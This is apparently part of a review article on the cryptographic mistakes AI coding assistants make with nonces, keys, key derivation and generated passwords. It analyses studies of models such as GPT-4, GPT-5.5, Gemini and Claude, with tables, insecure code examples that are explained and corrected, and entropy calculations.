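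That can still matter. If a clinic encrypts test results as "positive" or "negative" with a constant nonce, anyone who sees the encrypted records can sort the patients into two groups. Gueron and colleagues therefore recommend random nonces with this scheme too. They suggest using the scheme where uniqueness is hard to guarantee, such as when several machines encrypt under one key. Encryption has to read each message twice, so it runs at about two-thirds of the speed of AES-GCM, while decryption of messages of several kilobytes is within 5% of AES-GCM's speed.

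If nonces are long enough, a program can choose them at random, without a counter, and the chance of an accidental repeat is negligible. XChaCha20-Poly1305, a variant of ChaCha20-Poly1305, uses a 192-bit nonce. Even after 2^64 messages with random nonces, the chance of a repeat is about 2^127 / 2^192 = 2^-65. The extra length doesn't help if the program uses a constant nonce or if two copies of the program generate their nonces from the same seed.

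GCM itself may get a longer nonce. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that participants at two workshops had described the 2^32 cap as a significant problem. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version with 192-bit nonces and asks whether 2^64 messages per key would be enough. There was no draft text in June 2026, so programmers cannot choose this version yet. Rust already has a package for another extended-nonce design, but RustCrypto's *XAES-256-GCM* documentation warns that nobody has audited it.

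Another approach is to have the library choose the nonce. Amazon's *rand_nonce.rs*, part of a Rust encryption library, defines a key type called `RandomizedNonceKey` that generates a random nonce for each message. The application never supplies one, so neither a programmer nor an assistant can pass in a constant. The 2^32 cap still applies when this type uses ordinary AES-GCM.

A call that takes only a key can still be unsafe. Trail of Bits' *Carelessness versus craftsmanship in cryptography* (2026) criticises pyaes and aes-js, AES libraries for Python and JavaScript, for using a fixed default when the caller gives no IV. The example in the pyaes instructions passes only the key, so everyone who follows it gets the same IV each time. Trail of Bits reports that this default has led to many vulnerabilities. An assistant that has learned the example could reproduce the flaw, and its code would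 contain no constant IV for a reviewer to notice.

Mature libraries can also contain nonce errors. Anthropic's *ARIA-GCM Nonce Reuse in TLS 1.2 Record Encryption in wolfSSL* (2026) describes one in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts network connections. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found the fault by static analysis, without reproducing it in a running program. The library's maintainer rated it medium severity.

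For most application code, the best default is to generate a random nonce inside the function that encrypts, because the program then has no nonce state to keep between calls. Applications that encrypt a very large number of messages need a longer nonce or more frequent key changes. *Module aes_gcm*, in the developer documentation for the Bitwarden password manager, requires a new key for each small set of messages. A counter makes sense only if someone has worked out what happens to it when the program restarts, when a second copy runs, and when the system is restored from a backup.

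### The study of 240 Rust programs

The most detailed evidence on assistants and nonces is an April 2026 Rust study by Elsayed and colleagues. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for complete programs that encrypt and decrypt with AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. For each cipher, each model received four versions of the request and answered each version ten times, for a total of 240 programs. The researchers then tried to compile every program and looked for flaws in those that compiled.

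| Prompt | What it added to the basic request | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 21 of 60 |
| Constraint-based | The code must be secure, handle errors and compile | 14 of 60 |
| Chain-of-thought | Three questions to answer first, one on generating keys and nonces | 4 of 60 |
| Security-focused | Three mistakes to avoid, with instructions for avoiding each | 17 of 60 |

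Only 56 programs, or 23%, compiled, and 32 of those, or 57%, contained a vulnerability. The fault in all 32 was a call to `unwrap()` or `expect()` on an encryption or decryption step, which stops the program if the step fails. An attacker could therefore crash a server by sending a damaged message. The fault is worth fixing in a server, but it exposes no key or message, and it is harmless in a demonstration that decrypts only its own output.

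Two of the 32 programs also had a critical flaw. One reused a nonce and the other had a hardcoded key. These two are 3.6% of the compiled programs, which is the relevant figure for nonces and keys, rather than 57%. No program used a weak random number generator.

Gemini wrote the program with the reused nonce. In simplified form, it does this:

```rust
let nonce = ChaCha20Poly1305::generate_nonce(&mut OsRng);
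let first = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, message)?;
// later in the same program
let second = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, Payload { msg: message, aad: header })?;
```

The nonce comes from a cryptographic generator, so it would pass a check on the source of randomness. The mistake is reusing it for the second call, which also authenticates some unencrypted data (`header`). Generating another nonce before that call fixes the mistake.

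The program appears to encrypt the same message both times, so the XOR of the two encrypted messages is all zeros and reveals only that the messages are equal. Forgery is the more immediate problem, because the two calls authenticate different data under the same nonce. Someone who copies the pattern to encrypt two different messages would also expose their contents. The model wrote this program in response to the chain-of-thought prompt, just after being asked how to generate nonces securely.

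Gemini also wrote the program with the hardcoded key, "an example very very secret key," in answer to the zero-shot prompt. The same key appears in an old usage example for Rust's AES-GCM library, on docs.rs' *Crate aes_gcm*, along with a fixed nonce and several `expect()` calls. The model very likely learned the key from official documentation or from code that copied it. The example was meant to show how to call the library, but the code still runs with its key if someone leaves it in.

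### How the researchers looked for flaws

Elsayed and colleagues first ran CodeQL with 38 security queries for Rust. It gave two warnings, both false and both about the same GPT-4o program. Rust programmers often create a nonce as an array of zeros and fill it with random bytes on the next line. CodeQL reported the zeros as a hardcoded value and missed the line that replaced them. It also missed both critical flaws. This poor result rests on just two flaws that CodeQL could have found, and the researchers acknowledge that custom queries might do better.

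They therefore wrote their own analyser, with nine rules that search a program's text for patterns. One rule tracks the name of the nonce variable and raises an alarm if two encryption calls use it without new random bytes in between. Another finds each loop that encrypts and checks whether it also generates random bytes. This rule would wrongly flag a loop that correctly uses a counter for its nonces, although it raised no alarms in this study.

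To test the analyser, the researchers translated 20 examples from a Java benchmark into Rust. It found 14 of the 18 flawed examples, a recall of 78%, and raised no alarm on the two secure ones. It found only four of the six flawed examples involving IVs and nonces. The researchers checked every alarm on the models' programs by hand, so the two critical findings are sound, but the programs may contain others that the analyser missed.

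### What the Rust results can support

The abstract attributes nonce reuse to all three models, but the results contain only one case, from Gemini. Comparing the models would be unfair anyway, because they succeeded on different ciphers.

| Model | AES-256-GCM programs that compiled | ChaCha20-Poly1305 programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
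| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

The paper reports these counts out of 60, but each model generated 40 programs per cipher (four prompts with ten samples each), which matches the paper's totals for each cipher. GPT-4o's success rate with AES-GCM was therefore 45%, not the 30% in the paper.

A bigger problem is that the 240 programs are not independent. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much a model varies its answers, to zero, so ten answers to the same prompt are likely to be close copies. DeepSeek Coder's 20 compiled programs came from only two of its eight combinations of prompt and cipher, with all ten samples from each, so they may amount to little more than two different programs. GPT-4o's results were more mixed, so the samples were not always identical.

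The 95% confidence interval for critical flaws is 1.0% to 12.1%, but it assumes the programs are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. For the same reason, the absence of weak generators is less reassuring than it would be in 56 independently written programs.

The copies also affect the study's most surprising result. Chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to reason before it answers, cut the number of programs that compiled from 21 to 4. DeepSeek Coder's AES-GCM programs account for 10 of the 17 lost, since all of them compiled with the zero-shot prompt and none did with chain-of-thought. Without DeepSeek Coder, the number that compiled falls from 11 of 40 to 4 of 40. The drop may be real, but the evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that such prompts are unsuitable for cryptographic Rust code.

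The paper attributes 41% of compilation failures, and 82% of those with chain-of-thought, to invented library functions. Its main examples are `generate_nonce()` and `Nonce::generate()`, but `generate_nonce` is a real function. The security-focused prompt includes an instruction to use it, and the program with the reused nonce calls it and compiles. *aes-gcm 0.10.3*, the source code of RustCrypto's AES-GCM library, uses it in the opening example.

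A missing import is the more likely explanation. `generate_nonce` belongs to an interface called `AeadCore`, which a program normally has to import before calling the function. According to docs.rs, the function also requires an optional feature called `rand_core`. If either is missing, the compiler reports that it can't find the function, and a study could easily count that error as an invented function. `Nonce::generate()` is missing from the version that the prompts asked for, but RustCrypto's current documentation, *Crate aes_gcm*, uses it.

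The prompts specified version "0.10.x", which was ambiguous because the official examples changed within that series. The example in RustCrypto's *AES-GCM* documentation for version 0.10.1 uses the fixed nonce "unique nonce", while the one for version 0.10.3 generates a random nonce. A model that followed the earlier example would produce code that repeats the nonce whenever it is reused with the same key.

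These compilation failures also matter less for current assistants. The models in the study are old, and each had one attempt without seeing the compiler's errors. An agent can run the compiler, see that a function is missing and add the import.

The security-focused prompt seems to have worked only in part. None of the 17 compiled programs written with it reused a nonce or had a hardcoded key. But at least 13 of them must have had the error-handling fault, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction not to use `unwrap()` on encryption steps. According to the paper, none of DeepSeek Coder's programs had this fault, so all 32 faulty programs were among the 36 from GPT-4o and Gemini. Those 36 include all 17 security-focused programs, and only four of the 36 avoided the fault.

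### Reuse across files and restarts

A task that asks for one small program gives a model little opportunity to reuse a nonce. Many such programs create a new key for each run, then encrypt and decrypt one message, so even a constant nonce is never reused under the same key. The Gemini program failed only because it demonstrated a second way of encrypting.

Real applications encrypt many messages under a key that lasts for months, and the code that causes a repeat may be spread across several files. For example, one file loads the key, another creates an encryption object that stores a nonce, and a third calls that object for every customer record. The source contains only one encryption call, so a rule that looks for two calls with the same nonce variable misses the repeat. Even an analyser that follows data between files would not detect that a deployment script starts three copies of the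 service with the same key. The low count in the Rust study is therefore weak evidence of how often assistants get nonces wrong in whole applications.

Recent benchmarks have moved towards larger projects but don't clearly fill this gap. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on functions, files and whole repositories in seven languages, and *RealSec-bench* (2026) draws on real repositories and has a category for cryptography and web security. Either may include a nonce flaw, but neither seems to report a separate rate for nonce reuse. *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark for cryptographic code, counts static IVs, but these are only the most visible form of nonce reuse.

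Some repository tests could not detect repeated nonces. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) uses tasks from SecRepoBench, a set of 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. An agent's code counts as secure if it compiles and an input that used to crash the program no longer does. This works for memory errors, but not for repeated nonces, because they don't make the program crash.

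No published test from 2026 appears to measure whether agents' code keeps nonces unique across processes, restarts or restored backups. Such a test would be fairly easy to build, because programs normally store nonces unencrypted beside the encrypted data. A tester could run the service the agent wrote, restart it, start a second copy with the same key, restore an old backup, and then look for duplicates among the stored nonces, which would prove reuse. Finding none would not prove that the design is safe.

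## Creating, deriving and storing keys

Fresh nonces don't help if an attacker already has the key. A program either generates a key at random or derives it from a password, then must store it between uses and eventually replace it. Each step has a common mistake that doesn't stop the program from working.

### Generating a key

When no password is involved, a key should consist of random bytes from a cryptographic generator, and most libraries have a call that produces one. Python's `AESGCM` class has `generate_key(bit_length=256)`, and the Rust equivalent is `Aes256Gcm::generate_key(&mut OsRng)`. Java takes three lines:

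```java
KeyGenerator generator = KeyGenerator.getInstance("AES");
generator.init(256);
SecretKey key = generator.generateKey();
```

The common mistake is to type the key as text. The next example is from a program that ChatGPT wrote for Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*:

```java
byte[] key = "ThisIsASecretKey".getBytes("UTF-8");
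Key aesKey = new SecretKeySpec(key, "AES");
```

The phrase has exactly 16 letters because AES accepts only keys of 16, 24 or 32 bytes. A 15-letter phrase would cause an error, which a programmer or agent could remove by adding a letter. Another program in the same study used `a558d2e9v5y8n9d8`, which looks random but is just as visible to anyone with the code. A key that the assistant makes up is equally visible, and it doesn't come from a cryptographic generator.

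Some algorithms accept a key of any length, including HMAC, which computes a tag that reveals whether someone has altered a message. ChatGPT used `secretkey` as an HMAC key.

RSA, which uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt, also runs with keys that are too short. An attacker can compute the private key, rather than guess it, by factoring a large number in the public key, so RSA key length is not a measure of entropy. Mousavi and colleagues give 2,048 bits as the recommended minimum, but some of ChatGPT's programs specified 1,024 or 512. Researchers first factored a 512-bit number of this kind in 1999.

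### Deriving a key from a password

Turning a password into a key requires a key derivation function, a random salt and a high iteration count. A frequent shortcut is to hash the password once with SHA-256 and use the result as the key. This key has the right length and looks random, but attackers can test password guesses as fast as their hardware can compute SHA-256.

To catch this mistake, Elsayed and colleagues' Rust analyser raises an alarm if a key comes from the keyboard, the command line or an environment variable without passing through a key derivation function. This rule is too broad, because a service may correctly load a random 256-bit key from an environment variable, and nobody can guess such a key however fast the hash is.

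A simple calculation shows how much the iteration count matters. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, passwords of eight lower-case letters. Suppose an attacker's hardware can compute ten billion PBKDF2 iterations a second.

| Iterations | Where the figure comes from | Time to try every password |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | The level below which Mousavi and colleagues counted a misuse | 5.8 hours |
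| 10,000 | NIST's suggested minimum | 2.4 days |
| 600,000 | OWASP's recommendation as of May 2023 | 145 days |

The last two figures come from the documentation of AQtive Guard, a commercial tool for managing cryptography. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. A program with 1,000 iterations counts as sound in Mousavi and colleagues' study, although each guess takes an attacker only 1/600 of the computation it would take with OWASP's figure.

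The salt must also be long enough not to repeat. With 64-bit salts, a repeat becomes likely after roughly four billion passwords. AQtive Guard's documentation recommends at least 128 bits, which is the length the file-encryption program uses.

PBKDF2 needs very little memory, so an attacker can run many guesses at once on a graphics card. Newer functions such as Argon2id make each guess use a set amount of memory. The baseline setting for interactive use in libsodium, a widely used encryption library, requires 64 MiB, according to its page *The pwhash\* API*. A card with 16 GiB of memory could hold only 256 such guesses at once.

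NIST's *Recommendation for Password-Based Key Derivation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2010) approves PBKDF2. NIST (2023) decided to approve a memory-hard function as well, but the 2010 edition was still current in July 2026. An assistant that picks PBKDF2 has therefore not made a mistake, provided that the salt and iteration count are sound.

A program should also store the iteration count beside the salt. The file-encryption program hard-codes the count, so raising it makes every existing file unreadable. If each file stored its own count, new files could use a higher one and old files would still open.

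A login server, by contrast, only needs to check passwords, not recover them. A draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, forbids servers from storing passwords with reversible encryption or fast hashes such as SHA256. The server should store a salted, deliberately slow hash instead, so there is no key to protect.

### Storing a key

A key that encrypts lasting data has to survive a restart. A desktop program can use the operating system's key store or ask the user for a password. A service usually gets its key at startup from an environment variable set outside the repository or from a secrets manager, a separate system that releases secrets only to authorised programs.

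Java programs often use a keystore, a file that holds keys in encrypted form under a password. ChatGPT's programs for Mousavi and colleagues did this:

```java
char[] password = "MySecretPassword".toCharArray();
store.load(null, password);
```

The keys are encrypted, but the password that decrypts them is in the source code, so the program still has a hardcoded secret. When one secret protects another, the last one has to come from outside the repository. An interactive Java program can ask the user for the password with `System.console().readPassword()`.

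Reading the key from an environment variable can also go wrong. In Python, `os.environ["APP_KEY"]` raises an error if the variable isn't set, but `os.environ.get("APP_KEY", "changeme")` falls back to a key that anyone can read in the code. The fallback is convenient on a developer's machine, but a service deployed without the variable will encrypt real data under `changeme`.

### Replacing a key

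An owner has to replace a key when it leaks, when someone who knew it leaves, or when it reaches its limit of messages. The program must then encrypt new data under the new key while it can still read the old data. One way is to store a label with each encrypted message:

```python
KEYS = load_keys()      # for example {"2025-12": ..., "2026-12": ...}
CURRENT = "2026-12"

def seal(data):
    label = CURRENT.encode()
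    nonce = secrets.token_bytes(12)
    return label + nonce + AESGCM(KEYS[CURRENT]).encrypt(nonce, data, label)

def unseal(blob):
    label, nonce, body = blob[:7], blob[7:19], blob[19:]
    return AESGCM(KEYS[label.decode()]).decrypt(nonce, body, label)
```

Here `load_keys` stands for a call to the secrets manager. The label is not secret, but passing it as the last argument to `encrypt` makes GCM authenticate it, so decryption fails if anyone changes it. Once the program has re-encrypted the old data, the owner can delete the old key.

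A program with one hardcoded key and no labels cannot replace its key this way. Its owner has to release a new version, which cannot read existing data unless it also contains the old key. Deleting the key from the current source still leaves it in the repository's history. After a leak, even a well-run replacement does not protect encrypted data that an attacker has already copied, because the old key still decrypts it.

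None of the three studies below set a task on replacing keys, so they give no evidence of how well assistants handle this step.

### Programmers with an early assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) was the first user study of the problem and predates ChatGPT. Its 47 participants had up to two hours for a set of short security-related tasks. Most were university students, and 15% wrote code professionally. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

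One task was to write two Python functions that encrypt and decrypt a string with a given key. Seven of the 33 participants with the assistant (21%) wrote a secure solution, compared with six of the 14 without it (43%). About half of those with the assistant wrote something clearly insecure, such as a substitution cipher, compared with two of those without it. The assistant gave another participant code that encrypted correctly with authentication but didn't return the authentication tag, and the participant submitted it that way.

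The other cryptographic task was to sign a message with a given ECDSA key. Only one person with the assistant (3%) wrote a secure solution, against three without it (21%). Perry and colleagues say the most common error in the assistant group was unsafe randomness, which came from the choice of library. But that error was about as common without the assistant (64%) as with it (61%). A bigger difference was that the researchers could not rate 36% of the answers written with the assistant, against 14% of those written without it, often because the code didn't run.

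Participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs on every task. For encryption, those with insecure answers gave themselves an average rating of 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, though the second figure comes from just two people. One participant wasn't sure whether a key had to be prime (an AES key does not), planned to test the code later and decided to "trust my AI for now".

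The evidence that the assistant caused the insecure encryption is only suggestive. In a regression that controlled for participants' training and experience, the assistant's effect had a p-value of 0.018. If the assistant had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 1.8% of the time. Perry and colleagues lowered the significance threshold to 0.01 because they tested several tasks, and the result did not meet it.

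Both tasks also supplied the key, so the study shows how people chose ciphers and libraries with an assistant that is now very old, but not how they created or stored keys.

### ChatGPT's Java programs in 2023

Mousavi and colleagues covered more stages of a key's life cycle. In September 2023 they gave 48 Java tasks to GPT-4 and collected 30 answers to each. They left security out of the prompts to imitate ordinary developers. Of the 1,440 answers, 1,057 contained a valid program, and 946 of those used the programming interface the task called for. The researchers checked the cryptographic programs with CryptoGuard, a static analyser for Java, and then by hand. Around 70% of the programs contained at least one misuse.

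The rates varied widely between tasks. The table covers the eight functions that involve keys or random values and combines the three tasks for each function.

| Function | Programs checked | With misuse | Flaws found (number of programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key storage | 59 | 100% | Hardcoded password (59) |
| Symmetric encryption | 89 | 100% | ECB mode (86), constant or predictable key (37) |
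| Message authentication | 88 | 95% | Constant or predictable key (84) |
| Encryption in CBC mode | 86 | 91% | Constant or predictable key (77), predictable IV (71) |
| Key derivation | 69 | 86% | Constant or predictable salt (57), hardcoded password (33), under 1,000 iterations (3) |
| Digital signatures | 83 | 55% | Short key (45) |
| Asymmetric encryption | 85 | 24% | Short key (20) |
| Random numbers | 87 | 3% | Constant or predictable seed (3) |

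The salt was the main problem in key derivation. Few cases were flagged for using too few iterations, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the threshold was only 1,000 iterations.

Adding the words "in CBC mode" to an encryption task raised the share of programs with a constant or predictable key from 42% to 90%, likely because CBC needs an IV. The example that Mousavi and colleagues print declares the key and the IV together as constants at the top of the program. Tutorials often use this layout, and a model that reproduces it gets both values wrong.

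GPT-4 sometimes recommended SHA-256 in the text around its code while the code used MD5, a broken hash function. At least some of its mistakes therefore didn't come from a lack of knowledge, which gave later researchers a reason to test whether reminders would help.

### The same tasks in 2026

Lu and colleagues, at the University of Auckland, reused 36 of these tasks in 2026. They cover 12 functions with three wordings each. Eight of the functions are those in the table above, and the others are hashing and three parts of setting up a secure connection to a server. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B under 11 conditions, which differed in the help that the prompt contained. They collected 30 answers for each combination:

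2 models × 11 conditions × 36 tasks × 30 answers = 23,760 programs.

A program counted as valid if it used the required interface and compiled, after small repairs such as adding a missing import. The first author reviewed every valid program by hand, ran CryptoGuard on it, and then re-examined the cases where the two results differed. The review covered 13 kinds of misuse, all from Mousavi and colleagues' list.

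When the prompt contained only the task, GPT-5.5 wrote 1,019 valid programs in 1,080 attempts, and 373 of the valid programs (36.6%) contained a misuse. Llama wrote 973 valid programs, and 569 of them (58.5%) contained a misuse. These rates cover more than key handling, since a quarter of the tasks concerned secure connections.

GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes in random number generation, asymmetric encryption or digital signatures. Short RSA keys made about half of GPT-4's signature programs insecure, but GPT-5.5's and Llama's programs had none. Lu and colleagues identify key derivation, key storage and SSL sockets (one of the three secure-connection functions) as GPT-5.5's remaining weak points. But each function had only 90 attempts, so those three can account for at most 270 of the 373 flawed programs, and at least 103 must have come from other functions.

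Llama did worse. Every valid program it wrote for symmetric encryption, message authentication or key derivation contained a misuse, and so did all its programs for secure connections.

Lu and colleagues attribute the pattern to unstated requirements. A request for key derivation doesn't specify the salt, iteration count or handling of the password, and the model has to get all of them right. A simpler explanation, that the model makes mistakes when a secret has to come from outside the program, fits the results about keys at least as well. In the three functions where GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, a library call can create every secret the program needs. Key derivation and key storage need a password from outside, and the model has to decide where to get it.

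The prompt encouraged hardcoded passwords by asking for a complete program in a single class, "with a main function to test". A hardcoded password in such a program may be a demonstration placeholder, which does harm only if someone keeps it. The request for a test program therefore probably inflates the misuse rates for key storage in both studies. But it didn't make hardcoding unavoidable, since GPT-5.5 avoided it under the same instruction when the prompt contained a warning.

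### What advice and reference material changed

The simplest help was a general instruction to write secure, modern code and avoid insecure or outdated algorithms and modes. The other conditions added reference material. Lu and colleagues assembled 2,954 passages, mostly from official Java documentation and guides, along with 20 secure code examples and 13 short descriptions of known misuses. For each task, a search program picked five passages and put them in the prompt.

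Keyword search picks passages that share words with the task. Dense retrieval uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the task's. Lu and colleagues tried three such models on the whole collection, then used one to search each of four types of material separately.

| Help in the prompt | GPT-5.5: valid programs with misuse | Llama-3.3-70B: valid programs with misuse |
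|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| General security instruction | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Keyword search, all material | 13.2% | 50.6% |
| Dense retrieval, all material (three models) | 5.6% to 14.2% | 25.8% to 29.5% |
| Passages chosen by hand | 9.1% | 21.5% |
| Interface documentation only | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Official guides only | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Secure code examples only | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Known misuses only | 0.0% | 29.5% |

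The general instruction cut misuse by 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but only 5.2 for Llama. It didn't mention keys, salts or passwords, so a model had to infer that "secure" ruled out a password in the source code. Such instructions were also rare in practice in 2022, when only 1% of the prompts that Perry and colleagues collected mentioned security. Security instructions aren't always enough, since *CIPHER* found vulnerability rates of 56% to 89% even with explicit security prompts.

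Dense retrieval from the whole collection reduced misuse by 22 to 33 points across the two models. Keyword search reduced it much less for Llama, perhaps because it retrieved worse material. For half of the tasks, keyword search returned at least one passage that the first author considered relevant, compared with 86% to 92% of tasks for the dense methods.

The zero in the last row means that the reviewer found no misuse in the 1,016 valid programs GPT-5.5 wrote when given the list of known misuses. That list came from the same 13 categories that the reviewer used for scoring, so the programs may still have had other flaws. The result does show that GPT-5.5 can follow specific warnings, which is useful for anyone who can write them in advance.

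The whole collection included the list, so the same overlap affects searches of it, though to a smaller degree. About 14% of the passages that the most successful dense method retrieved were misuse descriptions. The cleanest evidence that reference material helps therefore comes from the conditions that excluded the list. Secure code examples alone cut GPT-5.5's misuse by 26 points, and official guides alone cut it by 23.

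For someone choosing between these methods, the misuse rate among valid programs can mislead, because programs that don't compile drop out of it. Lu and colleagues also report the share of all attempts that gave a valid program with no detected misuse. For GPT-5.5 with no help, the calculation is

(1,019 − 373) / 1,080 = 646 / 1,080 = 59.8%.

With the list of known misuses, it is

(1,016 − 0) / 1,080 = 94.1%.

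The list therefore gave 370 more usable programs from the same number of attempts. With it, GPT-5.5 produced just three fewer valid programs than with no help. When Lu and colleagues say the list reduced validity, they are comparing it with retrieval from the whole collection, where one method reached 100%.

The choice of measure matters more for Llama. Official guides cut its misuse rate by 19 percentage points, but they also made more of its programs invalid, so the share of usable programs rose by only 11 points, from 37.4% to 48.4%. Secure code examples raised that share to 76.7%.

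Users of a coding assistant can apply these results without building a search system. The nearest equivalent is a short list of specific rules in the prompt or the project's instruction file, requiring the assistant to generate keys with the library's own call, read passwords from outside the source, use a new random salt each time, and set the iteration count to a stated number. The last rule goes beyond the study, whose scoring would have accepted 1,000 iterations. Developers who control the model have other options, such as changing its internal activations, as in *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026).

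### What the study leaves out

Lu and colleagues tested one snapshot of GPT-5.5, from April 2026, with reasoning turned off. The model may write better code with reasoning on, but they did not estimate the difference. All programs had to compile under JDK 8, a version of Java from 2014, which may have led the models to use older coding practices. The programs were single files, and nobody ran them. One person judged all the valid programs, so it is unknown how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

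The 30 answers to each task are not independent evidence either. Lu and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole functions and tasks instead of individual programs. For GPT-5.5, all six main forms of help still had a clear effect. The apparent differences in how the two models responded to each type of material were too uncertain to rely on.

The models also had one attempt each, without tools or a chance to correct their code. An agent that can compile its code would fix many of the invalid programs, but it would need an analyser to notice a fixed salt or a password in the source.

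### Why the two rates don't form a trend

Mousavi and colleagues' 70% and GPT-5.5's 36.6% cover different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that misuse has halved. The 70% figure includes Google sign-in and fingerprint authentication, where every program that the researchers checked contained a misuse. Lu and colleagues left those tasks out. On the 36 tasks that both studies used, GPT-4's misuse rate was about 66%.

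The methods also differed, since Lu and colleagues added instructions about the program's format and used a different reviewer. Llama-3.3-70B is newer than GPT-4 and had a misuse rate of 58.5%, so a later release date alone doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

The share of attempts that produced a usable program is a somewhat fairer comparison because it includes the failures. GPT-4 succeeded in 300 of 1,080 attempts at the shared tasks (28%), Llama in 37% and GPT-5.5 in 60%. GPT-5.5 very likely improved on GPT-4, particularly as short RSA keys no longer appear, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Key storage and derivation remained weak.

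No published study appears to have repeated these tasks with a model newer than GPT-5.5. Two papers from October 2026 test newer models, but they cover many types of weakness and their results differ widely. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the 119 tasks of an existing benchmark, CWEval, using a system that looks up relevant CWE entries, writes its own tests and repairs the code. A single attempt passed both the functional and the security tests 92.1% of the time. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* tested six agents on 450 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure for 25.1% of them.

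The gap between those two results probably comes more from the difficulty of the tasks than from the models, and neither figure is a rate for key handling. Al Mamun and Uddin tested four open-weight models and found that adding retrieved CWE entries to prompts made the code more secure but less often correct. In one task, a model given these entries blocked the attack but also rejected ordinary lists of languages that the program was supposed to accept. Similar advice about keys could lead an assistant to change a salt or iteration count in a program with existing data, and every old file would then fail to decrypt.

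## Passwords and secrets that the model makes up

A hardcoded key such as `ThisIsASecretKey` is easy to recognise as a typed phrase. Assistants also write passwords and keys with a mix of capitals, digits and symbols that looks to a reviewer like the output of a cryptographic generator. The model writes these strings the same way it writes the rest of its answer, without using a generator, and someone who sends the same model a similar request may get the same string.

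A language model produces text in tokens, which are often whole words but mostly single characters inside a random-looking password. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A secure password generator also picks at random, but it gives every character the same chance, while a model gives most of the probability to the few characters that its training makes likely at that point.

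### Fifty requests for a password

The most detailed account of the problem is *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026 by the AI security company Irregular. Its researchers sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations. A typical answer had 16 characters, and several strength meters rated one such password at around 100 bits of entropy. But the 50 answers contained only 30 different passwords, and one password appeared 18 times.

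If the model had picked 16 characters evenly from the 70 that Irregular assumed, each password would have had 16 × log₂ 70 ≈ 98 bits of entropy. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, so the chance of even one repeat would have been about 1,225 / 2^98, or 2^-88. Strength meters can't detect uneven choices because they evaluate only one finished string.

The passwords also resembled each other. More than half began with the same capital letter, most letters of the alphabet never appeared, and no password contained the same character twice. Only about 16% of truly random 16-character passwords would have no repeated characters. Irregular suggests that the model avoids repeats because they look less random. Passwords from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also showed strong patterns.

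Press reports give different figures for Claude because Irregular ran more than one test. The Indian broadcaster NDTV described a run of 50 passwords that contained only 23 different ones, one of which appeared ten times.

### How many bits are left

Irregular estimated the entropy of the Claude passwords one position at a time. It counted how often each character appeared in a position and applied Shannon's formula, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each character. The first position had 2.08 bits, and all 16 positions together had about 27. If all 70 characters were equally likely, those figures would be 6.13 and 98.

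Even 27 bits is too high, because adding up positions ignores the links between them. Suppose a program tosses a coin to choose between two 16-character passwords that differ in every position. Each position has two equally likely characters, or one bit, so the sum is 16 bits. But the password has only one bit of entropy, because its first character determines the rest. In general,

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ),

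and the two sides are equal only if the positions are independent.

The repeated passwords suggest that 27 bits is a large overstatement. If one password has a probability of 0.36, the total entropy can reach 27 bits only if the distribution of the other passwords has about 41 bits. But three of the other passwords each appeared twice in the remaining 32 answers, which is hard to reconcile with so many possibilities.

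Irregular could use GPT-5.2's own probabilities to estimate entropy, because OpenAI's API returns the five most likely tokens at each step. One 20-character password had an estimated 20 bits of entropy, compared with more than 120 for a random one. The model gave one digit in the password a probability of 99.7%. This method takes the preceding characters into account, so it avoids the overstatement in the Claude figure. But the estimate covers only one password, and it is somewhat too low because the method treats all characters outside the top five as one.

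Shannon entropy is an average, so it hides the advantage of trying the likeliest password first. Min-entropy accounts for that advantage:

H_min = −log₂ (probability of the likeliest value).

For a value chosen evenly from 2^n possibilities, min-entropy is also n bits. For the Claude passwords, it is

−log₂ 0.36 ≈ 1.47 bits.

A single guess would therefore succeed 36% of the time. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for that probability, about 24% to 50%, still corresponds to only one to two bits. A login page that locks after five wrong passwords can stop a search through a million candidates, but not a correct first guess. Two owners who separately made this request would also get the same password at least 0.36² ≈ 13% of the time.

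These figures apply to one model and one wording of the prompt, without the hidden instructions that Claude's own apps add. An attacker usually doesn't know what an assistant was asked, so the first guess would succeed less often against a real service. However, the patterns also appear in real code. Irregular searched GitHub for password fragments typical of particular models and found dozens of matches, some in test code and setup instructions.

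### Why temperature doesn't help

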